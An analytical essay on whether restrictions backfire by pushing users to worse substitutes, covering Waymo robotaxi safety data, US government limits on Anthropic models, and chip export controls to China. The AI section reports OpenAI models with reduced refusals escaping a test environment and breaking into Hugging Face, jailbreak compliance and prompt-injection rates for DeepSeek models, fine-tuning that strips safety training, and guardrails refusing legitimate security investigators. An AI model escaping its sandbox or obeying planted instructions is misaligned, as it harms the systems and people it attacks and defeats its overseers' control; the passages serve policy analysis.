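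Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven in each county, for passenger vehicles only and excluding freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, which is the right comparison for a company that counts only its own cars. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles.

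Waymo then adjusts for the injury crashes that drivers never report to the police, which are 32% of the total by a federal estimate. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the result doesn't depend on it. Finally, Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have more crashes. The resulting human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's rate varies much less, so its reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles.

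In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, published an outside check on Waymo's own research. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They judged that only 22% of the crashes would have been reported. Over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of this kind than human drivers, and 81% fewer that caused injuries, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

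The IIHS found that Waymo's cars had crashes only 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, and 4% more often in Austin, though Waymo had driven few miles there. The San Francisco reduction is probably smaller than Waymo's own figure partly because it includes crashes without injuries, and partly because the IIHS compared the cars with drivers across the whole urban area.

Earlier peer-reviewed studies by Waymo's researchers had similar results. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is unlikely to be due to luck, because it has stayed near 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

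Part of the gap reflects empty cars rather than driving skill. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed had no one inside. In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 66% of crashes with human drivers and 28% of driverless crashes, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car had a passenger. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash causes an injury. They can't explain most of the difference in crash rates, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo's airbags fire whether or not anyone is inside.

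Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but an insurance study that Waymo cites found that they had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than recent models.

### Deaths and freeways

Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so average driving over Waymo's distance would involve about three, and chance alone would usually produce anything from one to six. Waymo therefore groups deaths with serious injuries. It also simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but a company's simulation of its own software is much weaker evidence than miles on the road.

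None of these crash rates cover freeways. Waymo has too few freeway miles to analyse, and its human benchmark also excludes freeways. Waymo's largest gains may not carry over to freeways, which have few pedestrians and hardly any intersections. Excluding crashes at intersections and crashes with pedestrians or cyclists raises Waymo's injury rate in cities from 0.18 of the human rate to about 0.33. Its rate of rear-end crashes, which are common on freeways, was only 48% lower than the human rate. Other drivers seem to cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes, since the IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

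Even 0.33 would be a large improvement, but it is extrapolated from slower roads and doesn't include the danger to construction workers that prompted the order.

The substitutes also differ. A passenger who can't take a robotaxi on the freeway may take the same robotaxi by a slower route through the city, call a human driver who uses the freeway, or catch a train. Nobody has published how many do each, so we can't tell whether the California order raises or lowers injuries. The case for the order rests on a specific fault that the company had already tried and failed to fix.

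### What would riders do instead?

A ban on city streets is easier to assess. If a robotaxi causes 0.18 of the injury crashes of a human driver over the same distance, each mile that moves to a human driver adds 0.82 of a human mile's injury crashes, and each mile that nobody drives removes 0.18. For a diversion share *d*, the change per robotaxi mile prevented is:

0.82*d* − 0.18(1 − *d*) = *d* − 0.18

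The break-even share is therefore 0.18. A ban raises injuries if human drivers take over more than about one in six of the miles.

No good study measures what robotaxi trips replace, but surveys of ordinary ride-hailing give a rough guide. Clewlow and Mishra (2017) asked users in seven American metropolitan areas how they would have travelled if services such as Uber had not existed. For 49% to 61% of trips, they would have walked, cycled, taken public transport or stayed at home. This leaves 39% to 51% by car. If the same shares applied to robotaxi miles, the results would be:

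| Share of miles that move to human drivers | Injury crashes after the ban, per million robotaxi miles prevented | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.77 | +3.10 |
| 51% | 1.92 | +1.25 |
| 39% | 1.47 | +0.80 |
| 18% | 0.68 | about 0 |

The real share is probably higher than 51%, because someone who loses access to a robotaxi can still call a human-driven one. (The table also treats walking and public transport as harmless, which slightly favours the ban.)

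Counting the miles robotaxis drive between passengers strengthens the case for the ban. If they drive two miles in total for every mile with a passenger aboard, each passenger mile causes 0.36 times as much harm as a mile driven by a human. The break-even share then doubles from 0.18 to 0.36 if the passenger would otherwise use their own car. It stays much closer to 0.18 if the alternative is a ride-hailing car that also drives around empty.

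The drivers who replace robotaxis may also be safer than average. Waymo's benchmark includes drunk drivers and teenagers, who rarely drive for Uber. Waymo says there are no public data good enough for a comparison with ride-hailing drivers. If ride-hailing drivers crash half as often as average, the break-even share is again 0.36. With both adjustments, the break-even share could reach about 0.7. But most people who lose access to a robotaxi would probably call a ride-hailing driver instead. Those drivers also cover empty miles, so the adjustment for empty miles would be small, and a ban on city streets would still be likely to backfire.

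Robotaxis could also increase traffic, just as critics fear cheap autonomous weapons would increase strikes. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel its safety gain. Its own crash rates imply a much higher threshold, since robotaxis would have to drive about 5.6 miles for each human mile they replaced before injury crashes returned to the old level.

### Should we wait for better cars?

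In 2017, before these data existed, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled the harm from delaying driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good*. They compared a policy that allows the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Nobody knew how quickly the cars would improve or spread, so they ran the model under many assumptions.

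Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that, over the long term, waiting to deploy driverless cars never saved more lives under any of the conditions tested, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Over the short term, early deployment saved more lives in nearly all conditions.

The United States had about 35,000 road deaths in 2015. In a simplified example where driverless cars cover a tenth of all miles, they would save 350 lives a year if they were 10% safer than human drivers and 3,150 if they were 90% safer. Waiting ten years for the better cars, instead of deploying the first ones now, would therefore lead to 3,500 more deaths. But if early deployment delayed the better cars, each year of delay would lead to 2,800 more deaths, and waiting would be the better policy if the delay exceeded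 15 months. The case for early deployment is therefore strong if having cars on the road helps engineers improve them, but weak if an early disaster sets the whole industry back.

This debate is largely out of date for Waymo, whose cars already pass the 75% threshold for injury crashes on city streets overall, though not in Los Angeles or Phoenix. The model matters more for other companies, but they don't publish enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate their crash rates or tell whether their cars are even 10% safer than human drivers. Requiring companies to report mileage as a condition of their permits would fix this without taking safe cars off the road.

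### Reasons to restrict them anyway

Waymo's cars all run similar software, so a fault can affect thousands of them at once, whereas when a human driver misreads a road closure, the mistake usually affects one car. Judging by its record, Waymo has avoided about 55 crashes involving death or serious injury. A bad update would cancel that gain if about one in 80 of the recalled cars had such a crash before anyone stopped the fleet. A good average record can't rule this out, because the next update could introduce a new fault. Shared software also lets a company repair every car overnight, but only if it knows how to fix the fault, and Waymo apparently didn't after the May incidents.

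Crash statistics also miss some kinds of harm. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed to them. Police data omit such vehicles too. The incidents behind the California order caused no reported collisions, so they would not appear in the figures. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, mentions videos of robotaxis stuck at railway crossings and stopped at intersections during a power cut. Blocked streets can delay ambulances and fire engines, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the resulting injuries. Such harm would have to equal about three injury crashes per million miles to cancel the benefit on city streets, which seems unlikely.

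Protecting public trust is a better argument for restrictions. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes damaged confidence and shut down whole programmes: the one that ended Cruise's, and one in 2018 in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. If a Waymo car killed a road worker, several states might ban driverless cars from all roads, and human drivers would take over most of those miles. A freeway restriction that prevents such a death could therefore save lives overall, even if the cars are already safer than human drivers on freeways. This argument is hard to test, and officials could use it to justify almost any restriction, so it is most convincing when they can point to a particular defect.

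The California order does this, and it also gives Waymo a strong reason to fix the defect, since the company loses business each week its cars are off the freeways. Officials have to check that the fix works and be willing to lift the restriction once it does. Waymo's cars returned to freeways within about three months of the May incidents, and by November they were driving into construction zones again.

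## Access limits and refusals in frontier AI models

A passenger who loses a robotaxi service has to find another way across town, but someone who loses access to a hosted AI model (one that runs on computers its developer controls or rents) can often switch to another within minutes. Researchers know much less about the dangers of these substitute models than about those of human drivers.

### The federal ban on Claude

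The order that removed Claude from the State Department arose from limits that Anthropic had set. Its terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and told defence contractors not to do business with it.

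OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on safeguards. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed them as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. If Amodei was right, Anthropic's refusal may only have moved the disputed uses to a supplier with weaker limits.

Civilian agencies reacted just as quickly, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Most of the work seems to have moved to rival American models. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported that the health department pointed its staff to ChatGPT and Gemini. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. But the National Nuclear Security Administration told its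 teams to pause projects that used Claude.

The State Department is the clearest case of a fallback to an older model. Nextgov/FCW reported that, according to a department memo, StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now", and that staff who had built their own chatbots on Claude had until March 6 to move them. The switch moved StateChat's knowledge cutoff back 13 months, to before the 2024 presidential election. Staff can fill such gaps by pasting in recent documents, but only if they notice the gaps. The switch reduced quality rather than safety, since both models come from American companies and have guardrails.

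The government feared that Anthropic might sabotage or disable Claude. Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and could not see what the Pentagon asked it. If so, Claude did almost no harm of this kind, so the break-even share is close to zero and even a slightly worse substitute makes the ban a net loss. In a separate case, a majority of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. That risk could matter for a weapons system, but it is a poor reason to replace a chatbot that diplomats use.

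The government-wide ban is now blocked, but the Pentagon's own ban stands. Lin paused the government's measures on March 26, and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, made Claude available again. On August 27 Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and the company was entitled to a permanent injunction. Agencies may still choose another supplier for ordinary reasons, so the State Department can go back to Claude but doesn't have to.

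On September 25, the Washington court upheld, by two votes to one, a designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree.

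### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5, then its strongest publicly available model, on June 9, 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using it or the more powerful Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

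DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* recounts that researchers at Amazon had prompted the directive by getting Fable to give information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the software flaws Fable had found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. The government lifted the directive on June 30 after Anthropic added guardrails. Fable returned to the public the next day, while Mythos 5 went only to government-approved American organisations, Newsday reported.

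The best public evidence on what users did in between comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to models from many companies. A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), used its data to calculate each company's share of the text that users sent to models in June. The last row below adds together DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent:

| Share of OpenRouter traffic | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
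|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Z.ai (GLM models) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Four other Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |

The table only weakly supports the post's conclusion that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The five Chinese developers' combined share of traffic fell from 66.8% before the directive to 65.8% at the end of the month, so GLM's gain could have come entirely from other Chinese models. The Chinese company Z.ai had also released GLM-5.2 on June 16, at about a tenth of Fable's price, and it would have attracted users anyway.

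Total traffic also grew by a third in June. Anthropic's share was smaller in the last week than in the first, but its volume had risen from about 4.6 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to 5.6 trillion. With Fable and Mythos switched off, all of that had to be older Claude models. If Anthropic had kept the 20.7% share it had in Fable's launch week, it would have handled about 1 trillion tokens more in the last week. Even if every one of those went to GLM, they would explain only about half of GLM's traffic. (Fable was available for only part of its launch week and might have kept growing, so the true shortfall could be larger.)

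OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because the service exists to make switching easy. Businesses that buy directly from Anthropic seem to have moved less. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on company spending records, found that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026*, which uses card data from Slash, another payments firm, found that Anthropic's share of AI spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 30%. Anthropic launched another model, Opus 5, on July 24, so Fable's return can't explain all of that gain. Anthropic's revenue growth did slow in June, mostly because of the directive, but has since recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*.

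Many customers may never have depended on Fable. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, published Ramp's breakdown of July spending on Anthropic's models. The older Opus 4.8 accounted for 28% of that spending. Every other model accounted for less than 10%, including Fable, which was back on sale all month. Fable's share was probably low because of its high price.

The move to Chinese models also started well before June. They had handled at least 30% of business traffic on OpenRouter every week since February 8, up from an average of 11% over the previous year, according to Park, who cites a CNBC investigation. Park adds that they usually cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American models. (CNBC's measure differs from the one in the table, so the levels aren't comparable.)

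The evidence suggests that most Fable users switched to older Claude models and fewer to rivals or Chinese models. No study had a control group, and the ban lasted only 18 days. A longer ban might have pushed more people to open-weight models, which no government can switch off. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) describes businesses' growing interest in such models for this reason, though that interest is hard to measure.

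When Fable returned, Anthropic built in a substitute. If the new guardrails block a cybersecurity question or certain coding tasks, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Some users complained that Fable had become worse at routine work, but a user who gets an answer from an older, guarded model has less reason to look for an unguarded one.

### The logs that guardrails blocked

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models and datasets, discovered that an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) had broken into some of its systems. Its security team needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agent had done. The team first tried hosted frontier models, but the models' guardrails blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

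The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company advised others to test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but said its experience was not an argument against guardrails on hosted models. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open-weight models, but its account of the refusals is plausible and OpenAI didn't dispute it.

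At the time, Hugging Face didn't know which model the attacker had used. The attack turned out to come from several OpenAI models, including one OpenAI had not released. The models had got out of a test environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability with their usual refusals reduced. The case therefore isn't evidence of whether criminals switch to open-weight models after a refusal. It does show that guardrails on commercial models hindered a victim while the intruder had hardly any.

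OpenAI (2026) responded by admitting Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted security teams fuller use of its models, and invited other defenders to apply. It announced this on July 21, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Five days is quick for vetting, but the investigation took hours, so vetting helps mainly teams that apply in advance.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had run into the same problem a year earlier, in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused to answer some of its questions. Anthropic worked with the agency to enable use that suited its mission. Because Anthropic knew who the customer was and could adjust the limits, the agency did not have to switch models.

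### Are open-weight substitutes less safe?

In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested several models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It reported in *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests to get past guardrails), compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

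These results are from September 2025 and cover a different company's models, so they are weak evidence about GLM-5.2. CAISI is also part of a government that wants American models to win, though others can repeat the tests behind its percentages. The planted instructions matter for cases like Hugging Face's because an attacker could leave misleading text in a log that the victim's model reads, although Hugging Face reported no such problem.

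The jailbreak results provide the numbers needed to run the break-even test for a malicious user. Suppose a government withdraws a guarded model that would have answered 8% of that user's requests, and the open-weight substitute answers 94%. If the answers are equally useful, the withdrawal backfires when more than about 8.5% (0.08 ÷ 0.94) of malicious requests move to the substitute. If the substitute's answers are only a quarter as useful, this break-even share rises to about 34%.

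Adding guardrails to a model that would otherwise answer everything cannot backfire among attackers, however many of them switch. An attacker whom the model refuses moves to an open-weight model that answers 94% of requests and is usually less capable, so the substitute does less harm than the original would have. Taking a guarded model off the market, as the June directive did, is therefore riskier than requiring guardrails on an unguarded one. The 0.085 overstates the risk in June, because people who lost Fable could still use other guarded models.

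The calculation leaves out monitoring. A company that hosts a model can look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop jailbreaks. When people run a model on their own hardware, no company can see how they use it. A jailbroken hosted model may be less useful to a criminal than an open-weight one that gives the same answers, because the criminal is more likely to lose access or be caught.

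The same lack of oversight benefits honest users. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials mentioned in its log left the company. Running a Chinese model this way doesn't send data to China, though using the developer's online service may. Some customers of hosted models already had little outside monitoring, so they would lose little of it by switching. For example, the version of Claude that Anthropic made for national security agencies gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

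### What attackers use

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. CyberScoop wrote in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to hosted models.

This is good evidence that attackers use substitutes, but it doesn't show that limits on the best models caused them to switch. Some attackers would choose open models for their low price alone. The market in resold access is a clearer sign that the limits have an effect, since few people would buy from an illicit reseller if they could open an account themselves. This market also means that some attackers still use hosted models, where the provider might catch them.

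The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If attackers had free use of the strongest models, they might well be attacking in ways that ordinary precautions don't stop. The pattern may therefore reflect leakage, with the limits reducing the sophistication of attacks more than their number. But the agency's report can't rule out that attackers use familiar methods simply because they still work.

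### The open-weight paradox

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, April 2026) gives the fullest version of the displacement argument for AI models. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that if governments restrict AI models without offering supervised alternatives, they will move the risk somewhere harder to see. In that case, Gomes expects employees to use unapproved tools, countries to depend more on foreign cloud companies, and some demand to go to suppliers outside Western rules.

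Much of the argument against restricting open-weight models is about what poorer countries would lose. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the specialised chips that AI needs. Most governments can't train a frontier model, but they can download a smaller one and adapt it to their languages and laws. This is a strong reason to keep open-weight models available, but it is about lost benefits and would hold even if restrictions pushed nobody to a worse substitute.

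There is less evidence that people actually switch to something worse. Gomes cites smuggling under American export controls, which involves chips rather than models, and other researchers' prediction that people will evade controls on computing. Gomes also notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. That shows how many substitutes exist, but their number grew while governments placed hardly any limits on models, so restriction can't be the main cause of the growth.

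The most direct evidence is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders that the research firm Gartner ran between March and May 2025. It found that 69% of their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. This supports the claim that some employees keep using AI tools their employers have banned. The survey can't be used to estimate a diversion share, because it counts organisations rather than people. If a company had 300 employees who used chatbots before a ban, its security chief would give the same answer whether three or all 300 kept using them, so the result is as consistent with a diversion share of 1% as with one of 100%.

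The employees in the survey also weren't turning to cruder technology. Most prohibited public AI tools are ordinary chatbots that the employer hasn't approved, so the main danger is that company data leaks out. An employer can reduce that risk by providing an approved chatbot, the kind of supervised alternative Gomes recommends.

Gomes also argues that limits on open-weight models miss the real weakness. Anyone with a model's parameters can strip out its safety training with a little extra training, but Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that customers could do the same to a hosted model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, for less than $0.20 through OpenAI's retraining service. This is a fair point against treating hosted models as safe, but a hosting company can respond by screening the training examples or shutting down the service, which nobody can do for a model on someone else's computer.

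Gomes would put controls in the chips that run AI models instead of restricting the models themselves, and would set up an international body that does for AI some of what the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. Gomes acknowledges that chips already in use lack such controls. People could therefore avoid the controls by using older chips. This would be another case of grandfathering, and it might last as long as the old chips could still run dangerous models.

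### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Researchers have used a proper control group to study one earlier ban on an AI model. On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country until April 28. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared the output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in other European countries. They used hourly data on more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

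The researchers found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. To see how people had adapted, they compared Italy with combined data from other countries that had followed the same trends before the ban. Italy had more Google searches for tools that get around internet blocks, and more use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. The most likely explanation is that many programmers soon regained access to ChatGPT.

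The effect on productivity is less clear than this suggests. In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users and found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code just after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Because the estimated effect depends so much on the sample and the measure, it is weak evidence of how much Italians lost.

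People who got around the ban used the same product, not a more dangerous one, so the ban had little chance of backfiring. Data on searches and Tor traffic don't show how many users regained access. The ban also gave the regulator leverage. OpenAI added an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training, and those changes also applied to people who had never lost access.

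Italians had few good alternatives to ChatGPT in 2023, which made workarounds attractive. By June 2026, Fable users could choose among several models that were nearly as good, so they had little reason to evade the block. As substitutes improve, bans on a single model should lead to less evasion and more switching.

### Why keep the limits?

Limits on the strongest models can be worthwhile even if attackers eventually get something similar. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and defenders can use that time. In April 2026 Anthropic gave an early version of Mythos only to selected government and technology partners, including companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so they could find and fix weaknesses in their software. The public got Fable two months later. Attackers could no longer use the flaws that the partners had fixed in those two months,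 whatever model they had. The benefit shrinks if defenders are slow to install the fixes or if open-weight developers catch up faster.

Guardrails also stop people who aren't very determined. Someone who impulsively asks a chatbot for help with a crime may give up after a refusal, whereas a professional will install another model or buy resold access. Professionals probably do most of the damage, so even if most casual abusers give up, guardrails may not prevent most of the harm. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many people fall into each group.

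Guardrails prevent some harm by refusing attackers. Their main drawback is that they also refuse defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators, which prevents no harm and wastes time during an emergency. Vetted access reduces this problem and leaves the guardrails in place for everyone else. Like easy access to buprenorphine for opioid users, it gives the people most likely to switch a supervised option before they look for an unsupervised one.

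Vetting works best for large organisations that a provider can easily identify. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software, or a hospital in a country the provider knows little about, may struggle to qualify. The June directive would have excluded every foreign defender, however well vetted. Some approved users will also abuse their access or have their passwords stolen, so providers still need to monitor them.

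Even approved defenders will sometimes prefer an open-weight model, because using a hosted one still means sending the logs to its provider. Hugging Face would have had that reason to use GLM-5.2 even if no guardrail had blocked its requests. An organisation with sensitive data and enough hardware could reasonably arrange vetted access to a stronger hosted model in advance, and also set up an open-weight model on its own machines for material it can't share.

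## Export controls on AI chips

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of these chips to China, mainly to slow the development of AI that could help the Chinese military. Nvidia and other critics argue that the controls backfire because they give Chinese chipmakers, especially Huawei, a market they would have struggled to win.

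Testing this requires deciding what counts as harm. The US government treats advanced computing in Chinese hands as a risk, and the calculations below are based on that view. Chinese companies and their customers would count much of the lost computing as harm.

### Four years of rules

The first controls covered the fastest AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department expanded them in October 2023 and December 2024, according to ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. Nvidia responded to the first two rounds with weaker chips that stayed just inside the limits. The H800 matched Nvidia's flagship H100 in arithmetic speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. After the 2023 rules banned the H800, Nvidia designed the H20, which had about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory, so it still ran trained models well. The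 Trump administration blocked the H20 too, but reversed the decision a few months later. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* criticised the block as a tactic that might buy time but was not a grand strategy.

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Licences reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. But Chinese companies could rent computing from data centres abroad without a cap, including on Blackwell chips.

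The Commerce Department moved to close that gap on November 16, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's arithmetic speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s in 2024, so the threshold is high enough for ordinary business use but too low for training a leading model.

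Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Nvidia said the same week that it was no longer shipping the H200 to China.

### Huawei's chips

The most obvious substitute for an Nvidia chip is a larger number of weaker Chinese ones. Analysts compare chips by how many Nvidia H100s each is equivalent to. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, put Huawei's Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and Nvidia's B200 and B300 at about 2.5, so it takes more than three 910Cs to replace one B200 or B300. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs, equivalent to some 690,000 H100s, as well as 600,000 of an older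 chip.

Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate the computing capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They estimate that it is equal to about 81,000 H100s, though it could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times that capacity.

Weaker chips also use more electricity for the same amount of computing. Three of Horinger's four AI buildings are running. If they account for three quarters of the site's estimated 286 megawatts, each H100-equivalent there needs about 2.6 kilowatts, compared with roughly 0.7 in a rack of Nvidia B200s. At 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, the difference costs about $1,000 a year per H100-equivalent, which is small next to a chip price of tens of thousands of dollars. The extra electricity use adds to pollution and is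 a nuisance to Huawei's customers, but it doesn't limit the substitution much because China has plenty of power stations.

Feith, a former US official, cited an estimate that the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei only 62,000 to 160,000, or about 1% to 2% as many. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, are far less confident that Huawei's output will stay small. China owns several hundred older lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with deep ultraviolet light. A factory can expose the same layer several times to make finer circuits than these machines were built for, though each extra exposure adds cost and defects. Fedasiuk and Torres expect the machines to be able to print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that go into chips) in 2026.

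These two views differ less than they seem to. Each 910C contains two dies, so two million dies would make one million chips, equal to about 300,000 B300s, or 4% of the American total. Five million dies would bring Huawei to only 11%.

Besides a processor die, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that feed data to the processor quickly. The United States restricted the sale of HBM to China in December 2024. Downing (2026) reports in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that no Chinese manufacturer makes HBM in volume yet, and that Huawei ships its own without naming the source. Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months, but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand.

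Huawei's share of the Chinese market, which critics of export controls often cite, can grow even if Huawei sells no more chips. Analysts expect domestic chips to take 90% of that market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. If Chinese companies sell 500,000 chips and Nvidia sells a million, the domestic share is a third. If a ban then cuts Nvidia's sales to 50,000, the domestic share rises to 91%, but the country gets 63% fewer chips. Market share also leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

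### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered some very large deals, including one worth $2.5 billion. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would buy about 60,000 chips. The November 2026 rule followed revelations about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that US officials were investigating for supplying American computing to Chinese customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have ended up in China. At the same price per chip, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, but most of them may have stayed in South-East Asia for Chinese companies to rent.

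A smuggled chip is physically identical to a legal one, so it adds as much to China's computing power. It costs the buyer more and comes without the manufacturer's support. It is worse for the US government than a licensed sale, because officials don't know who has the chip and can't attach conditions to its use.

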